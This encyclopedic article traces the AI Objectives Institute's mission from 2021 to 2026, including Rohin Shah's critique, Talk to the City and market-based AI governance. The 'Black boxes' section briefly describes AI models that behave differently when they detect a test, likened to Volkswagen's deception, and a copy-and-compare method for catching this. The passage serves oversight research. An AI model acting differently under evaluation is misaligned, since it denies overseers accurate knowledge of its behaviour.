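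Dai suggested the theory of the second best as further reading. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when a market departs from the ideal in several ways, correcting only one of them can make things worse. A steel monopoly, for instance, limits output to keep its price up, which also limits its smoke. If a court breaks up the monopoly, steel becomes cheaper but pollution rises, and without a charge for smoke the breakup may do more harm than good. This is a problem for any plan to decide on each of a market's missing components separately. AOI could have replied that it is also a reason to model the repairs together, which an "algorithmic approach" might do better than a legislature that passes one law at a time.

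Dai ended by asking how well AOI knew the large existing literature on market failure and government failure, and how its approach compared. No reply by Eckersley is on record. *All of pde's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's list of what he posted there, has only two entries, and Dai was responding to the later one. The lack of a reply matters because the most exact version of AOI's goal, reducing both kinds of failure, is also the one that sounds most like ordinary economics. AOI's addition was the comparison with AI, which Dai did not find convincing.

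### Black boxes

Rohin Shah, who had reported the launch in his newsletter, doubted that the comparison would help with AI. A forum user who had read AOI's website and watched the kick-off call wanted to know how promising the approach seemed to AI safety researchers. The user also wondered whether a solution to alignment might resemble a well-regulated market among ever more competent companies.

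Shah was generally sceptical. Anyone who intervenes in capitalism, he argued, has to treat people as black boxes, meaning that one can observe what they do but not the process inside that produces it. AI researchers face no such restriction, so they would be "shooting yourself in the foot", as he put it, if they confined themselves to methods that also work on an economy. He gave two examples of what they could do instead:

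1. They can inspect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, closely enough to understand exactly what algorithm they implement. Nobody can do this with the people in a market, so institutions have to be designed around not knowing.
2. They can copy a model, for instance to check whether it uses a concept consistently. Nobody can put a person in exactly the same situation twice, if only because the person remembers the first time.

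Being able to make copies would have helped greatly against Volkswagen's kind of deception. A researcher can start two identical copies of a model, give only one of them signs that it is being tested, and compare the results. Economic regulation has nothing close to this, because an inspector cannot rerun a company's past to see what it does when it expects no inspection. The method is limited because the researcher must guess which signs the model would detect.

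Inspecting weights was much further off. In 2021 researchers could explain small parts of some neural networks, but not the complete algorithm of a large one. As long as that is so, the methods people developed for dealing with each other remain somewhat useful for dealing with large models. They may also be useful when one company has to deal with another company's AI system and is not allowed to inspect it.

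Shah's objection therefore counts against relying only on lessons from capitalism, which AOI had not proposed to do. It still lowers the value of those lessons, because researchers who can inspect a system's internals have less need of rules made for systems they can't inspect. When the user also asked about earlier work on the subject, Shah knew of little that was public. He named only *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which draws a parallel between contracts and AI objectives, though he did not think it was closely related.

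He found it more plausible that ideas from AI alignment could improve capitalism, though he added that he knew much less about that. The factory example suggests one reason for caution there too. Inspection and copying are among AI researchers' best tools, but neither works on the factory's owners, so AOI would have had to improve the economy with other tools.

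## The founding mission after Eckersley's death, 2022 to 2026

Eckersley died on 2 September 2022, about a year after the launch. Deger Turan then led AOI as its first President and CEO. He had founded Cerebra Technologies, which tracked shifts in public opinion for governments, hedge funds and retailers. According to Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan*, at AOI he built a team, raised money and developed Talk to the City, a program that analyses what large groups of people think. In 2024 he became CEO of the forecasting platform Metaculus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*. Colleen McKenzie, who worked with him on Talk to the City, has served as AOI's Executive Director. Brittney Gallagher was still on the Talk to the City team in May 2024.

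### The mission's later wordings

In February 2023 AOI published a whitepaper called *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*. In a forum post the same year, AOI named three directions for its research:

1. Sociotechnical alignment, which meant ways of building AI that make both AI systems and institutions easier to govern.
2. Scalable coordination, which meant helping much larger groups to deliberate and cooperate.
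3. Human autonomy, which meant protecting people's ability to think and act for themselves as AI spreads.

The post's guiding principle was differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come early. AOI planned to model this as a game with many rounds. In each round, civilisation uses some of its new capabilities, and its choices increase or reduce its autonomy in the next. AOI also planned to prototype the Open Agency Architecture, which splits a problem among limited, checked components, some human and some AI, and has people oversee the connections between them.

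AOI clearly kept one idea from the 2021 plan, that solutions to the problems of technical systems might carry over to social systems, and the reverse. But the post does not mention markets or capitalism, and discusses governance instead. Eckersley had wanted to find out which incentives were missing and add them. AOI now saw it as an advantage that its new strategy could make progress "without directly opposing existing incentive gradients", though it added that this could complement efforts to change incentives.

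The next description of AOI again paired AI with the economy and used Eckersley's word "objectives". Civic Tech Field Guide (2023), a directory of technology for public participation, last updated its entry on AOI in March 2024. By then AOI was working to put "genuine human objectives" at the core of both AI and "future economic systems", with the help of "broad public input and scalable cooperation". The word "future" is a change, since the launch plan started from harm that capitalism was already doing. Public input is also an addition. It reflects a position on how society should choose its economic goals, the kind of position Eckersley had said AOI might carefully take.

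An undated description quoted on the P2P Foundation's wiki is much narrower. It presents AOI as a lab "building AI tools for coordination and deliberation" and does not mention what might be wrong with the economy. The part closest to the old argument is AOI's interest in experiments outside the usual path of for-profit ventures, as Let's Encrypt had been.

By March 2026 AOI's homepage described a lab "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures". It listed AI, markets and bureaucracies as large-scale systems that could serve humanity's interests. This is close to the 2021 mission, because including bureaucracies restores the regulatory half of Eckersley's goal. The subject is narrower, however. A smoke tax would have been central to the launch argument but has little to do with the future of AI.

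The same text lists "free markets" with public input and cooperation as things that would help AOI reach its aims, so it treats markets both as a system to harness and as a means to those aims. Eckersley might have accepted both, since he did not want to dismantle markets, and a factory that pays for its pollution can still trade freely. Other readers take "free" to mean free of such charges, and the homepage does not define the term.

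### Talk to the City

Opinion polls reach many people but ask narrow questions. Focus groups allow long answers but stay small, because somebody has to read everything. Talk to the City is meant to remove this trade-off. Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, described how it works:

1. An organisation asks its members an open question and uploads their answers, which can be text or recorded interviews.
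2. A large language model reads all the answers and drafts a list of topics and subtopics.
3. The model extracts the main claims from each answer and files them under these topics.
4. It merges claims that mean the same thing.
5. The program sorts the topics by number of claims and produces a report. A reader can go from a topic to a claim, and from there to the words or video clip behind it.

A report on about 100 paragraph-long answers usually cost less than $10, according to AOI's *Process Card*, a technical summary from May 2024.

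The first version also had a chatbot for each cluster of opinion that let users question a simulated group. Turan showed it to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, in a meeting recorded in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*. Turan said that the AI would "probably not" represent the community accurately, and that he would not launch it as a fix for democracy. He thought it was more useful as a research aid for finding where two groups disagree. The links to people's own words are a sounder basis for trust because readers can check them.

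AOI's most thorough test used interviews with 12 formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. The model extracted 529 claims, and reviewers flagged 26 of them (4.91%) as inaccurate or misfiled. They could correct 11 and removed the other 15. The model's typical mistake was to merge two related but distinct claims. It did not invent any. Results elsewhere were somewhat worse, with up to 10% of the extracted opinions in some reports duplicated or in the wrong place.

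These figures cover only the claims the model extracted, so a reviewer can't flag an opinion it left out. Turan and McKenzie found that language models were better at broad themes than at specific, interesting details, so unusual views are probably the most likely to be left out. They also warned that training a model to be inoffensive may distort its account of people with offensive opinions.

In the factory example, the government could learn from a consultation that the neighbours mind the smoke, and so discover a missing component of the objective. It would not learn that the harm comes to 150, and the consultation would not make the owners pay. A consultation might help the neighbours organise the bargain that Dai had in mind, but each would still save money by letting the others pay.

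Whoever runs the consultation still chooses the goals. AOI intended the tool for leaders who want to avoid imposing their own framing through narrow questions, but those leaders decide whom to ask and what to ask, and they can edit the model's instructions, including the themes of the main topics. The tool also doesn't determine how much each person counts. One of its early users, the Mina Foundation, governs a blockchain project whose members have influence in proportion to the tokens they own, which is closer to a market than to an election. Fewer than half of the members responded, and many of those voted without giving reasons, which left the model little to summarise.

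McKenzie argued in a talk for the Foresight Institute that votes and stated preferences are not enough, partly because people change their minds and partly because of the paradoxes of social choice. In the best-known paradox, majority preferences form a circle much like the one in Eckersley's 2019 paper. If one voter ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. McKenzie proposed deliberation, in which people explain their reasons and may discover the values behind their preferences. Talk to the City supports only part of that, since people submit their answers separately and have no built-in way to respond to each other.

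Mowshowitz had accused AOI of wanting to put AI under democratic control. Summarising opinions for a union or a ministry falls far short of that, but in the same meeting Tang told Turan that the ministry was using transcripts from two public workshops, in Taipei and Tainan, to align TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model, with written principles. In this case public consultation directly influences what an AI system aims at, and political factions would have a reason to fight over who attends such a workshop. People still did much of the reading and summarising, so this was not an achievement of AOI's software.

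### Markets as Learning Optimizers

Markets as Learning Optimizers is the AOI project closest to the founding idea. It compares optimisation in AI with optimisation in social systems to understand how both behave and how to align them. AOI does not appear to have published results from it.

A textbook market shows what such a comparison could find. Gradient descent trains a neural network by calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error, then moving every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that at price *p* buyers want 10 − *p* units of a good and sellers offer *p* units. At a price of 3, buyers want 7 units and sellers offer 3, a shortage of 4. If the price rises by a quarter of the shortage at each step, it goes from 3 to 4, then 4.5, then 4.75, and approaches 5, where supply equals demand.

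This is gradient descent too. The quantity that falls is the total gain that buyers and sellers would expect if they could all trade as much as they wanted at the current price:

V(*p*) = (10 − *p*)²/2 + *p*²/2

The slope of V is 2*p* − 10, which is supply minus demand, so V falls when the price rises in a shortage. At a price of 3, V is 29, but trade cannot produce gains that large because buyers cannot get the 7 units they want. At a price of 5, supply equals demand and V reaches its minimum of 25. This is also the largest total gain that trade can produce, the sum of *v* − *c* from the launch argument.

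The two systems can also fail in the same way. If the price moves by the whole shortage or surplus at each step, it jumps from 3 to 7, falls back to 3 and never settles. Engineers see similar behaviour when they train a network with steps that are too large.

Dai had objected that nobody can set an objective function for a market. In this example nobody sets V, yet the price moves as if to minimise it.

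AOI's policy lead and several co-authors did publish on markets, but their paper, *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), is about using markets to control AI. It describes mechanisms that measure, price and reduce the risk of an AI system, ranging from voluntary self-governance to government mandates with penalties.

Insurance is one such mechanism. If an AI product has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 in damage, an insurer must charge at least 10 to cover it. A safety measure that halves the risk lowers that minimum to 5, so the developer gains by adopting any such measure costing less than 5. This adds the missing term *h* to the developer's decision, much as the smoke tax did for the factory's owners. It works only for damage that the developer would have to pay for, because an insurer has no reason to charge for losses that the law lets fall on outsiders.

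### Charitable status and the institute in 2026

AOI is now a charity in its own right under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its Every.org profile gives 2024 as the date for this status, and an earlier grant is consistent with that. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, Jaan Tallinn gave AOI another $492,000 for general support through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process in the first half of 2023, and a different charity, The Goodly Institute, received the money on AOI's behalf.

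That October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, announced a recommended grant of $500,000. It was for Talk to the City and Moral Mirror, a prototype that uses AI to help people keep a journal and reflect on themselves. About half of the $992,000 from the two grants was for software that helps people express or examine what they want. AOI could spend the rest on any of its work, including research on markets.

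Other projects have dealt with the economy more directly. AOI set up an observatory to find early warning signs and root causes of disruption in supply chains, where AI can speed up both deliveries and breakdowns, as Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Supply Chain Observatory* explains.

Talk to the City was still running in September 2026. Aspen Digital's *Allegra Cohen* lists Cohen, who previously worked at the US defence research agency DARPA, as AOI's Program Director and the person in charge of Talk to the City. It is less clear who leads AOI itself. MATS's *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*, a mentor page for a research training programme, still listed Turan as President in August 2026, but the biography on the same page describes that as a past job, so the title is probably out of date.

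In March 2026 AOI was advertising for economists, engineers and writers. Its newsletter had become less frequent, with issues in September 2024, December 2024, June 2025 and February 2026, according to Reletter's *AOI's Newsletter*.
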